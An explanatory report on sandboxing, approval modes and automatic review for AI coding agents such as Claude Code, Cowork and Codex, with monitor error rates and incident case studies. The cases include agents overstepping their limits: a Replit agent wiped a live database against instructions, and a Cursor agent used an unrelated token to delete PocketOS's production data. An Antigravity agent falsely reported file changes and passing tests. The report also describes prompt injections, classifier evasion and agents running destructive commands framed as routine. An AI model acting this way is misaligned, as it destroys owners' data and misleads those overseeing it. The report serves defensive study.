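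Rules on outbound traffic from commands often don't cover the agent's other tools. As of November 2026, Cowork's network permissions did not apply to web search, web fetching, MCP servers or Anthropic's Chrome extension, according to Anthropic. Codex's web search also has its own setting, which in May 2026 defaulted to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hostile text on live pages, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

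Anthropic says it also received three reports, between mid-2025 and January 2026, of other containment flaws, which let a project's files run code in Claude Code before the user had answered the trust prompt. Claude Code was reading the project's settings too early, and Anthropic fixed this by making it wait until the user accepts the prompt.

Anthropic concludes that widely used components such as virtual machine software held up, while parts it had built itself failed. OpenAI's Windows project had a similar result, with Windows Firewall replacing the improvised network block that had been its weak part. Both companies are describing their own products, but few other detailed accounts exist. Willison often complains that makers document their sandboxes too poorly for users to know how far to trust them, but he praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

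### Cowork's local virtual machine

Because Cowork is meant for office workers, Anthropic wanted limits that didn't depend on their approval. At launch in January 2026, the whole agent, including the agent loop, ran in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access no files on the host except those in the folder the user had selected and in Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the keychain, the host system's password store.

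Inside the virtual machine, the script from the Codex example couldn't have read the key or changed the startup file, because neither file existed there. It could still have damaged the selected folder or sent the folder's contents to a permitted site.

This design also had no component outside the virtual machine that could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected prompt or a careless approval can influence that decision.

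When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork's file and web tools then kept working during a failure, while commands reported "workspace unavailable". Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to communicate with other programs there.

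Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts generated code. The virtual machine does restrict the code, but the agent's file tools now run on the host too. Permission checks in the application keep those tools inside the connected folders, whereas in the original design the virtual machine contained no other files. Anthropic built the checks itself, and it says that components it builds itself tend to be the ones that fail. Cowork also offers a read-only mode for folders and a mode that allows changes but not deletion. Both limit what a faulty command can do to the files.

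### What security software and logs record

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which monitors the processes on a computer for signs of an attack. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their EDR couldn't inspect its virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. EDR could show that the virtual machine was running, but not whether a script inside it was sorting invoices or stealing them. EDR can monitor code in an operating-system sandbox because its processes run on the host.

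As a partial substitute, Anthropic supports exporting activity records through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. Administrators can examine these records afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Codex can export similar records, including approval decisions and the results of tool calls. In May 2026, this export was off by default and omitted prompt text unless an administrator chose to include it. OpenAI says it keeps such records of its own use of Codex.

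A company needs both the agent's log and EDR records. The log might show only that the agent ran a build script and received a success message, while EDR could show that the script opened a file of keys. Neither reliably identifies an attack. Anthropic points out that when hostile text causes an agent to send data through a permitted tool, the log contains an ordinary, authorised request. The records are more useful after an attack, when someone has to work out which files left the computer and which keys to revoke.

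Cowork's logging coverage has also changed. The architecture overview, which describes local sessions, states that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, Anthropic's interface for company oversight tools. By November 2026, the Compliance API captured Cowork use on the web and on phones. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 5 list further security controls for Enterprise plans, several of them in beta. A company that approved or rejected Cowork because of its logging should check what is logged now.

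### SideKernel

Developers who want to run a terminal agent in a virtual machine have to set one up themselves. Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built SideKernel to make this easier on a Mac. It runs Claude Code in a microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. Cloud companies commonly use microVMs to run untrusted code.

The user types one command, and SideKernel starts a new microVM and shares the current folder with it. If the agent needs another file from the host, the user has to approve the transfer outside the microVM. Claude's login details also stay outside, where a small program adds them to the agent's requests. The only exception is the first login, which happens inside the microVM. SideKernel then moves the details to the Mac's keychain and deletes them from the microVM.

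SideKernel can also block all outgoing network access except to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to work. Files left Cowork through this same API, so allowing it safely requires checking more than the destination. SideKernel couldn't limit access to a list of other sites, so the agent had either full network access or access only to the API.

Prasakis accepted two risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder. SideKernel also makes any network service that starts inside the microVM available on the host's loopback address. This lets developers preview a website as usual, but malicious code could offer a harmful service the same way.

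Prasakis tested whether SideKernel and four similar products had built-in support for 23 tasks, such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests alone. The tests show whether a feature exists, not how well it works or how secure it is. He did not measure how much SideKernel slows the agent down or how much memory it uses. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so a cautious owner would treat it as a prototype.

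His survey suggests speed is not the main obstacle for most people. Of the 33 current and former users of isolated environments, 8 complained about setting everything up from scratch, 8 about network connections and 7 about sharing files, while only 4 said the environment was slow. A Linux microVM also can't run Mac software, so someone building a Mac app would need a different kind of sandbox to test it.

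### Cowork's move to the cloud

On October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans began running on Anthropic's servers. Tasks that users had started on their own computers before that date still run on those computers.

On Team and Enterprise plans, whether users can choose where tasks run depends on whether their organisation has turned on the new interface that combines chat and Cowork. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, tasks in that interface always run in the cloud. Users without the new interface can choose with the "Run new tasks in the cloud" setting. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says tasks run in the cloud without making this distinction, so Team and Enterprise users should check the setting itself.

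Running Claude's code in the cloud protects the user's computer and local network from that code. Anthropic removes the temporary cloud environment when the session ends.

Running code on a server doesn't protect what the user has connected to Claude. While the desktop app is open, Claude can still change files in connected folders, use local MCP servers and control a browser or, if the user allows it, the screen. It can reach connected email and document accounts even when the computer is off. Malicious instructions in an invoice could therefore still lead Claude to forward the user's mail.

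Moving tasks to the cloud also creates two concerns. Anthropic's servers process any local file that a cloud task opens, which may rule out cloud tasks for someone whose client contracts require files to stay on the computer. Cloud tasks also share Claude's memory with the user's chats, which local sessions did not, so a harmful instruction saved to memory in a chat could affect a task, and vice versa. Users can turn memory off for a task before sending its first message.

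The move makes Cowork more like a browser agent on a remote server, but with access to local folders. It is a clear improvement for someone who mainly fears a runaway script, but a much smaller one for someone whose most valuable information is in a connected mailbox.

Codex's cloud version has no link to the user's computer, and it keeps the user's stored secrets, such as keys, away from generated code. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, each task begins with a setup phase that can use the network and those secrets. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. This design doesn't suit a task that needs a key throughout, such as managing a live server.

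### A separate computer

Of the 26 people in Prasakis's survey who used an isolated environment, only 2 had a separate machine for their agents. A separate machine takes the most work to set up, because the owner has to install the tools, keep the system updated and copy files back and forth.

An agent on a second computer can use ordinary software without a sandbox's compatibility problems, and a runaway command can't reach files on the main computer. The owner can also install security software that inspects every process. But signing in to a password manager, a main email account or a synced browser profile on the second computer would give the agent much of the access the owner meant to withhold. The second computer can also reach other devices on the home network unless the owner puts it on a separate guest network.

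A separate computer is most useful when the agent controls the screen, because a sandbox for commands doesn't limit that control. If the second computer has no private files or important logins, the agent can reach much less. The owner loses this protection by running agent-written programs on the main computer.

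## Deciding which actions need approval

A sandbox limits what generated code can do unaided. The owner still has to decide what happens when the agent needs to go beyond those limits, or uses a tool they don't cover, such as a connected mailbox. The agent can ask about every action, run listed commands and ask about the rest, let a model screen its actions, or skip approval. As of November 2026 for Claude Code and Cowork, and May 2026 for Codex, the products used these names:

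| Choice | Claude Code | Cowork | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Manual mode | "Manually approve" | `untrusted` policy, which asks before any command except known-safe reads |
| Allow a list | Allow rules | Connector tools set to "Always allow" | Rules for the start of a command |
| Let a model screen | Auto mode | "Automatically approve" | Auto-review |
| Skip approval | `bypassPermissions` | "Skip all approvals" | Full access |

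During 2026, Anthropic changed its defaults from asking the user for approval to screening actions automatically. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, and adds that a downloaded project's settings can't switch the user into auto mode or turn approvals off. On October 22, Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. As of May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

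### When a command hides its effect

The first two choices depend on the text of a command. Suppose the agent on the example laptop writes a 200-line script called `tidy.py` and asks to run `python3 tidy.py`. The prompt names the script but doesn't show what it does. The script might compress the website's images, or delete the ones it identifies as duplicates. The owner would have to read the script to find out, and even then its effect could depend on another file that it reads as it runs. A rule that permits this exact command also permits running any version of the script that the agent writes later.

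*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked a command's text but didn't detect its effect. In the paper's example, a user runs an ordinary build command in a project that includes a malicious package. The build reads the user's login key and changes the terminal's settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build command. Adding more rules doesn't solve this, since Claude Code already had about 150 default rules and Codex had 120. People mostly report failures, so the study can't show how often filters work.

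Users often make their lists of commands that can run without approval too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active terminal users had written their own rule for shell commands by June, and many of these rules allowed any shell command or any Python script. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise entries such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Even that entry can be unsafe, because it runs whatever code the project's tests contain.

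### What the 93% figure measures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's August post gives 97% and says users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate for prompts to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

The approval rate is the share of all prompts that users accept, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions they let through. If 2 prompts in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all prompts. Someone who approves 93% rejects 70 prompts, which could include both harmful ones or neither. People also reject safe commands when they want the job done another way.

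Measuring a miss rate requires knowing which actions are harmful. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers used Claude Code in a test environment, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, a miss rate of 86.4%. The share who caught it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and people who are may be more careful because they have something to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected.

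People did better in a study that described actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Each prompt included the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a typical coding agent shows one line of code. Some of the overreaching actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but clearer prompts plausibly account for some of the gap.

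More approval prompts can also make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending every action to the reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. The paper's result comes from the model, not from a study of people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, so a product shouldn't treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

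According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of monitoring only works if the user is present and can recognise trouble.

### How sandboxing changes the number of prompts

Anthropic reported that Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

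The two figures aren't comparable because Anthropic's measures the change in the number of prompts, while OpenAI's measures the share of actions that needed approval. OpenAI gives no count for Codex without a sandbox. A sandbox that doesn't suit the work can also create prompts. Zhong and colleagues describe products that offer to rerun each blocked command outside the sandbox, which leads some users to turn the sandbox off.

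### Automatic review

In automatic review, a second model call takes the place of the person answering the prompt.

In auto mode, Claude Code runs file reads, specific commands on an allowlist and edits inside the project without screening. Other shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block an action. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The tool calls include any scripts the agent writes, so the classifier can judge the contents of `tidy.py` as well as its name. Auto mode also suspends rules that would allow any Python script to run. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. Claude Code returns to asking the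 user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Cowork also screens actions, but it doesn't screen connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Anthropic's published error rates are for Claude Code, so they are only a rough guide to Cowork, which has different users and tasks.

Codex reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox or opening a new website. Its reviewer also receives the results of tool calls, which help it work out where a file name or address came from but expose it to text that strangers wrote. Under the default policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. In May 2026, Codex ended its turn if the reviewer denied three actions in a row or 10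 of the last 50 it reviewed.

The table gives the published error rates. A miss is a harmful action that the reviewer allowed, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocked. OpenAI publishes the share of harmful actions caught, so its miss rate in the table is 100% minus that share.

| Reviewer | Test set | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
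| Claude Code | 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study | 11% | – |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
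| Codex | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% | – |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

The 17% miss rate comes from real incidents, so it is more informative than the synthetic results. But it represents only about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

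OpenAI's false-alarm rate counts a denial as wrong whenever a user had approved the same request. But tired users also approve harmful requests, so some of those denials may have been correct.

Unclear requests make automatic review much less reliable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode with 128 prompts that deliberately left the target or acceptable risk unclear. Of the 160 actions the classifier screened, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Across all 253 actions, including edits inside the project that auto mode doesn't screen, the miss rate was 81%. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. The results are still a good reason to name the exact files or servers in a request and say what the agent must leave alone.

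The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned also covered Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. AI Now's researchers got a hidden program to run in both products while automatic review was on. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

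### A screening calculation with invented figures

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2 of them harmful. A model screens them all, with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

- **Harmful actions that pass:** 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 on average
- **Harmful actions stopped:** 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- **Harmless actions stopped:** 998 × 0.01 = about 10

The model makes roughly 12 stops, of which about 1.8, or 15%, are justified. The rest are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is low, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

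If stops go to the owner, an owner who has seen mostly false alarms might also approve half of the actions that were rightly stopped. The average number of harmful actions that run would then rise from 0.2 to 1.1. An agent that responds to a stop by finding a safer method reduces this risk, because the owner sees fewer prompts.

The result is still far better than a person reviewing all 1,000 actions, who would let through about 1.7 of the 2 harmful ones at the miss rate from Anthropic's tester study. But over 10,000 actions with 20 harmful ones, the chance that the model misses at least one is about 88%, if its misses are independent. Screening therefore doesn't replace limits on what a single action can damage.

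### Granting narrow permissions

An owner can decide in advance which files and commands a task needs and refuse the rest, instead of judging actions one at a time. Many people find it hard to write such rules. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action.

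A research system called CapScope draws up the permissions from the user's request. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe how it works:

1. Before the agent reads any file contents, a model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and fixes the permissions outside the model's context, so nothing the agent reads later can add to them.
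3. When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the harness gives the sub-agent a narrower set of permissions for its part of the task.
4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the particular agent that made it.

Each permission, called a capability, combines an effect (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as a folder or a command. A call runs only if the agent holds a capability that has the call's effect and a scope that covers the call. An agent with write access to `src/` can change `src/fees.py`, but read access alone isn't enough.

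Suppose one sub-agent runs a project's tests without write permission, and another repairs the code. If the test results contain a malicious instruction to replace a security key in the source code, the first sub-agent can't carry it out. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the change, because the repair requires editing source code.

The researchers tested this on five small Python projects with one bug each. They placed a hostile instruction in one of five places, such as a README or the test output, and ran every combination three times under each of four setups. The instructions asked for plausible project work that wasn't needed to fix the bug. All 300 trials used the same model, Qwen3.5-flash.

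| Setup | Hostile action ran | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of banned actions made almost no difference because the hostile actions looked like normal work. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the hostile action in 34 runs, so the protection came mainly from the permission check. CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the setup without limits, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, the predicted permissions were too narrow for the repair. The clearest drawback was the added time, partly because agents kept retrying after a refusal.

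CapScope was tested on five small projects with one model, so the results don't show how it would handle a large project, where it is harder to predict which files a task needs. It also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it holds, or an allowed test command from running malicious project code. Bouras and colleagues therefore say CapScope still needs a sandbox. Owners can apply part of the idea now by examining unfamiliar material in a read-only session and starting a separate session to make changes.

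### A rule for choosing a mode

The amount of approval an action needs depends on whether the owner can undo it, whether it reaches beyond the project, and whether the agent has read anything in this session that a stranger could have written. Sending data counts as irreversible.

| Action | Only trusted content read | Untrusted content read |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone and stays in the project | Run without approval | Run without approval, in a sandbox with no network access |
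| Can be undone but reaches beyond the project | Allow a narrow listed command, or use automatic review | Ask |
| Can't be undone | Ask | Block, and let the owner do it by hand |

On the example laptop, the agent could edit a page of the website without approval if the owner has a saved copy. A change to an editor setting elsewhere on the disk would go to automatic review. Deleting a server would require the owner's approval, but if the agent had just read the support mailbox, the owner should delete it personally.

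A browser agent has fewer actions in the first row, because websites often offer no way to undo a purchase or a sent message. A button's label, like a script's name, may also not show what it does. Permission to use a whole site is therefore too broad if the site handles money or mail, and the agent should ask before each payment or message.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes a similar rule that lets low-risk actions run, requires approval for risky ones and forbids others. It does not test whether this improves decisions, leaving that to future work.

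The rule is hardest to apply when an action's effect depends on something the approval prompt doesn't show. A Git command that is otherwise harmless can destroy unsaved work, and an upload that may be routine for a private project exposes the code if the project is public. Anthropic has added checks for both cases to auto mode, but a person answering a prompt may not think to check whether work is unsaved or the project is public.

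A script such as `tidy.py` can also belong in any row, depending on its contents. If the owner can't tell which row applies, the safest choice is to treat its effects as impossible to undo, or to run it on a copy of the files.

Almost every programming session includes material from strangers, so applying the right-hand column strictly would bring back many of the approval prompts that cause fatigue. Keeping most work inside a sandbox reduces the number of prompts, but steps that look harmless individually can still cause harm together, such as copying a key into the project and later publishing the project. The owner therefore has to check what the project contains before approving publication.

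## Preventing and repairing damage from mistaken commands

An agent can destroy data without an attacker, and neither a tired owner nor an automatic reviewer will catch every mistake, so the owner also needs a way to recover the data. The reported cases involve four mechanisms, often in combination: the agent acts on false assumptions about the machine, a command affects more than intended, a failed step appears to have succeeded, and the agent uses a login that happens to be accessible.

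### How a harmless request destroys files

The model's only information about the computer is the text in its prompt, which can be wrong or out of date. If the user renames the invoice folder halfway through a task, the model's next command still uses the old name. *Cross-Project Context Bleed & Directory Drift*, a user's report about Google's coding agent Antigravity, describes an agent that received a task in one project, then wrote files and ran commands in another project's folder. A command that is correct for one folder can do damage if it runs in another.

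A small slip can also widen a command's scope. On a Mac or Linux computer, `rm -r invoices 2024` deletes two items, "invoices" and "2024", rather than a folder called "invoices 2024", because the terminal treats a space as a separator unless the name is in quotation marks. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, recounts a much larger case from October 2025. The developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a delete command from the root of his Linux system, the top folder that contains everything else. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, but a user's own documents don't have that protection.

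Every terminal command returns a number, zero for success and anything else for failure. If the harness drops that number or cuts off the error message, the model may continue as if the step had worked. In *“Accept all” reports success without filesystem writes or real test execution*, another Antigravity user describes an agent that listed its file changes and printed passing test results, although six checks of the disk found none of the changes. Someone who deletes the old version after such a message is left with neither version. Joining dependent commands with `&&` is a partial remedy, because in most terminals the second command then runs only if the first succeeded.

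In the fourth mechanism, the agent's own login doesn't work, so it finds and uses another. The possible damage depends on what that other login permits, which may be unrelated to the task.

### The Gemini CLI case, command by command

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, had destroyed his files. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage give these steps:

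1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the test folder it was working in and move the contents to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was in, so it ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create a new one. The two dots mean "the folder above this one", which should have been the desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk covers files but not subfolders, so the subfolders stayed behind, and the agent then tried to move them separately.
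4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. It couldn't find the folder either and declared the loss "irreversible".

In an explanation written with the help of AI, Gupta said that step 2 had failed without a visible error. Each file in step 3 would then have taken the missing folder's name and overwritten the one before it. WinBuzzer repeated this account, and in June 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* still described the files as permanently deleted.

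The overwriting almost certainly didn't happen. Several readers on Hacker News pointed out that `move` stops with an error if told to give many files a single name. One reader said it creates the missing folder instead, but that wouldn't overwrite anything either. According to Microsoft, the version of the command in PowerShell, the newer Windows terminal, renames the first file when the folder is missing, then reports an error because that name is already taken.

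Gupta later found the files in the top folder of his C: drive and apologised for the alarm, according to a reader who quoted his reply on GitHub. One reader had suggested that the agent was reaching the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk, so the two dots led to the folder above the link instead of the desktop. That would fit where the files turned up, but nobody confirmed it. The case therefore involved a mistaken view of the machine, and the damage was a misplaced folder.

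The agent's limits made the mistake harder to correct. Its commands could move files out of the project folder, but it reported that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside it. Gupta also said that the analyses he got from Gemini and Claude had misled him.

The overwriting that Gupta described can still happen when an agent moves files one at a time. If the folder `archive` doesn't exist, `mv a.pdf ../archive` renames the first invoice `archive`, and `mv b.pdf ../archive` replaces it with the second. On a Mac or Linux, this normally happens without a warning. Windows usually prompts for confirmation, but according to Microsoft, the `/y` switch turns off the prompt, and a computer's settings may already include it. Adding a slash after the folder name prevents the problem, because `mv a.pdf ../archive/` fails if the folder is missing. The `-n` option also prevents `mv` from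 overwriting an existing file. An owner can add both safeguards to the agent's instruction file, although the model may not always follow them.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder describes the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

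A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the service. According to a summary on Bubbles, its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

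The deletion also erased the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Particle News reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, which left its customers without current reservations and new sign-ups. Railway later restored the missing data from its own off-site disaster backups. It also fixed the outdated part of its system that had deleted the volume immediately, and added a delay before deletions become final.

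Most of this account comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Railway's changes support his complaint about the missing safeguards, but they don't excuse PocketOS for having no independent backup less than three months old. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have prevented it by limiting what the token could do.

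### Harm through the computer and harm through a credential

In July 2025, a hosted agent, rather than a desktop one, caused a similar loss. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, which hosts both the agent and the code it writes. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, it ran a database command that wiped everything.

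| | Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Rename a folder and move its contents | Work on an app, with no changes unless approved | Routine task in a test environment |
| Action | Moved the files to an unexpected place | Ran a command that wiped the live database | Deleted a storage volume |
| Permission that allowed it | The user's own rights on the computer | The agent's access to the live database | A token made for managing web addresses |
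| Loss | None that lasted | Live database, until its recovery | Live database and recent backups, until their recovery |
| Recovery | The user found the files | Lemkin eventually got the data back | An old backup, then the host's off-site copies |

The harm in the Replit case came entirely from the agent's access to the live database. The agent had no access to Lemkin's computer, so a sandbox there would have made no difference. In the Gemini case, the harm came entirely from the agent's access to the host, and no password was involved. The PocketOS case involved both kinds of access. The agent read a file it didn't need, then used the token from that file on a remote server.

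An owner can separate the two kinds of risk by asking what the agent could destroy without passwords or tokens, and what someone with those tokens could destroy from another computer. Sandbox limits and local backups address the first risk, while tokens with fewer permissions and backups at another provider address the second. Codex's default network block would have stopped a command like the one that deleted the PocketOS volume, but a developer who lets the agent publish updates to the hosting company has probably allowed the connection such a command needs.

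The first reports of both July 2025 cases wrongly said the data was permanently lost. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no way to restore Lemkin's project, but WinBuzzer reported a week later that he had recovered his data. Other reports of losses deserve the same caution. flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* quotes press coverage saying that several Antigravity users reported on Reddit that the tool had wiped parts of their projects without permission. Such posts are evidence that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, but not of how often this happens or whether the files were recoverable.

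### A study of risky requests

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues measured in July 2026 how readily agents run destructive commands on request. This is separate from how often agents run them by accident. The researchers used an existing collection of 750 unsafe operations, 30 for each of 25 risky scenarios. They first asked each agent directly to carry out an operation. Then they presented the same operation as part of a routine software-testing job and revised the request if the agent refused or failed. Each run took place in a fresh container, and an operation counted only if records of the agent's actions or changes to the files showed that it had taken place.

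The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.1, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three research frameworks with several models. The table shows how often the two commercial agents carried out the operation.

| Agent | Form of the operation | Asked directly | After the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Ready-made code | 79.65% | 96.67% |
| Codex | Description in words | 80.39% | 100% |
| Claude Code | Ready-made code | 69.81% | 92.45% |
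| Claude Code | Description in words | 61.44% | 86.87% |

After the full test, the study reports lower overall rates of 73.61% for code and 53.93% for descriptions. The code rate matches the average for the research frameworks without the two commercial agents.

These rates measure compliance with risky requests, so an owner can't use them to estimate how many files an agent will delete by mistake in a year. The agents also didn't all face the full 750 operations. In the code test, the published counts for Codex imply 570 operations, and Claude Code's percentages are consistent with as few as 53. Both models are older than the current ones. Still, the results suggest that the owner shouldn't rely on the agent to refuse a destructive command when the task makes that command look routine.

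### Preparing for a mistake

Fortune (2026) notes that some programmers let Claude Code act with fewer checks to save time. Backups should therefore work even if nobody reads the approval prompts.

| Protection | What it can bring back or prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Earlier saved states of the project | Files nobody added to it |
| Snapshot outside the agent's reach | Whole folders or databases | Changes since the last snapshot |
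| Trial run | Prevents deletions the owner spots in the list | Commands and scripts with no trial mode |
| Deletion prompt | Prevents deletions the owner refuses | Overwritten or emptied files |
| Separate credentials for live services | Prevents changes to the live service | Damage on the computer itself |

**Version control.** A Git commit is a labeled, saved copy of a project's files, so committing before each agent task gives the owner a state to return to. However, a commit contains only files that someone has added to Git. It leaves out untracked files, which are new files nobody has added yet, and files on the project's ignore list, which often include local databases and settings that contain keys. Running `git status --ignored` lists both kinds, so the owner can see what needs another backup.

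Some of Git's own commands also destroy work. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, and `git clean` can delete untracked files. Committed work is much safer, because Git normally keeps removed commits for some weeks. In the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, one developer described recovering a commit that Claude had removed with `git reset --hard` while correcting a mistake. But the commits are lost too if the agent deletes the `.git` folder, where Git stores the project's history. A second copy on a service such as GitHub protects against this, as long as the agent's login can't delete that copy or rewrite its history.

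**Snapshots** are copies of a disk or database at one moment. The owner should check whether the agent could delete each one with the permissions and keys it can reach. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the recent backups. An agent can also delete backups on an external drive that stays plugged in, if it can write to the drive. A folder that syncs to the cloud is a poor backup by itself because deletions sync too, though many services keep older versions for a while. The agent can't delete copies held by a backup service if the service's password isn't on the computer and the backup program can add copies but not remove them.

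Before a large deletion or move, the owner can ask for a **trial run**. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that Git would delete, and many PowerShell commands accept `-WhatIf`, which describes an action without performing it. The owner should check the full location of each listed file, since a familiar file name in the wrong folder is easy to miss. A script the agent wrote has a trial mode only if someone builds one, and that mode may also contain mistakes. It is safer to have the agent move unwanted files to a holding folder, which the owner empties a week later.

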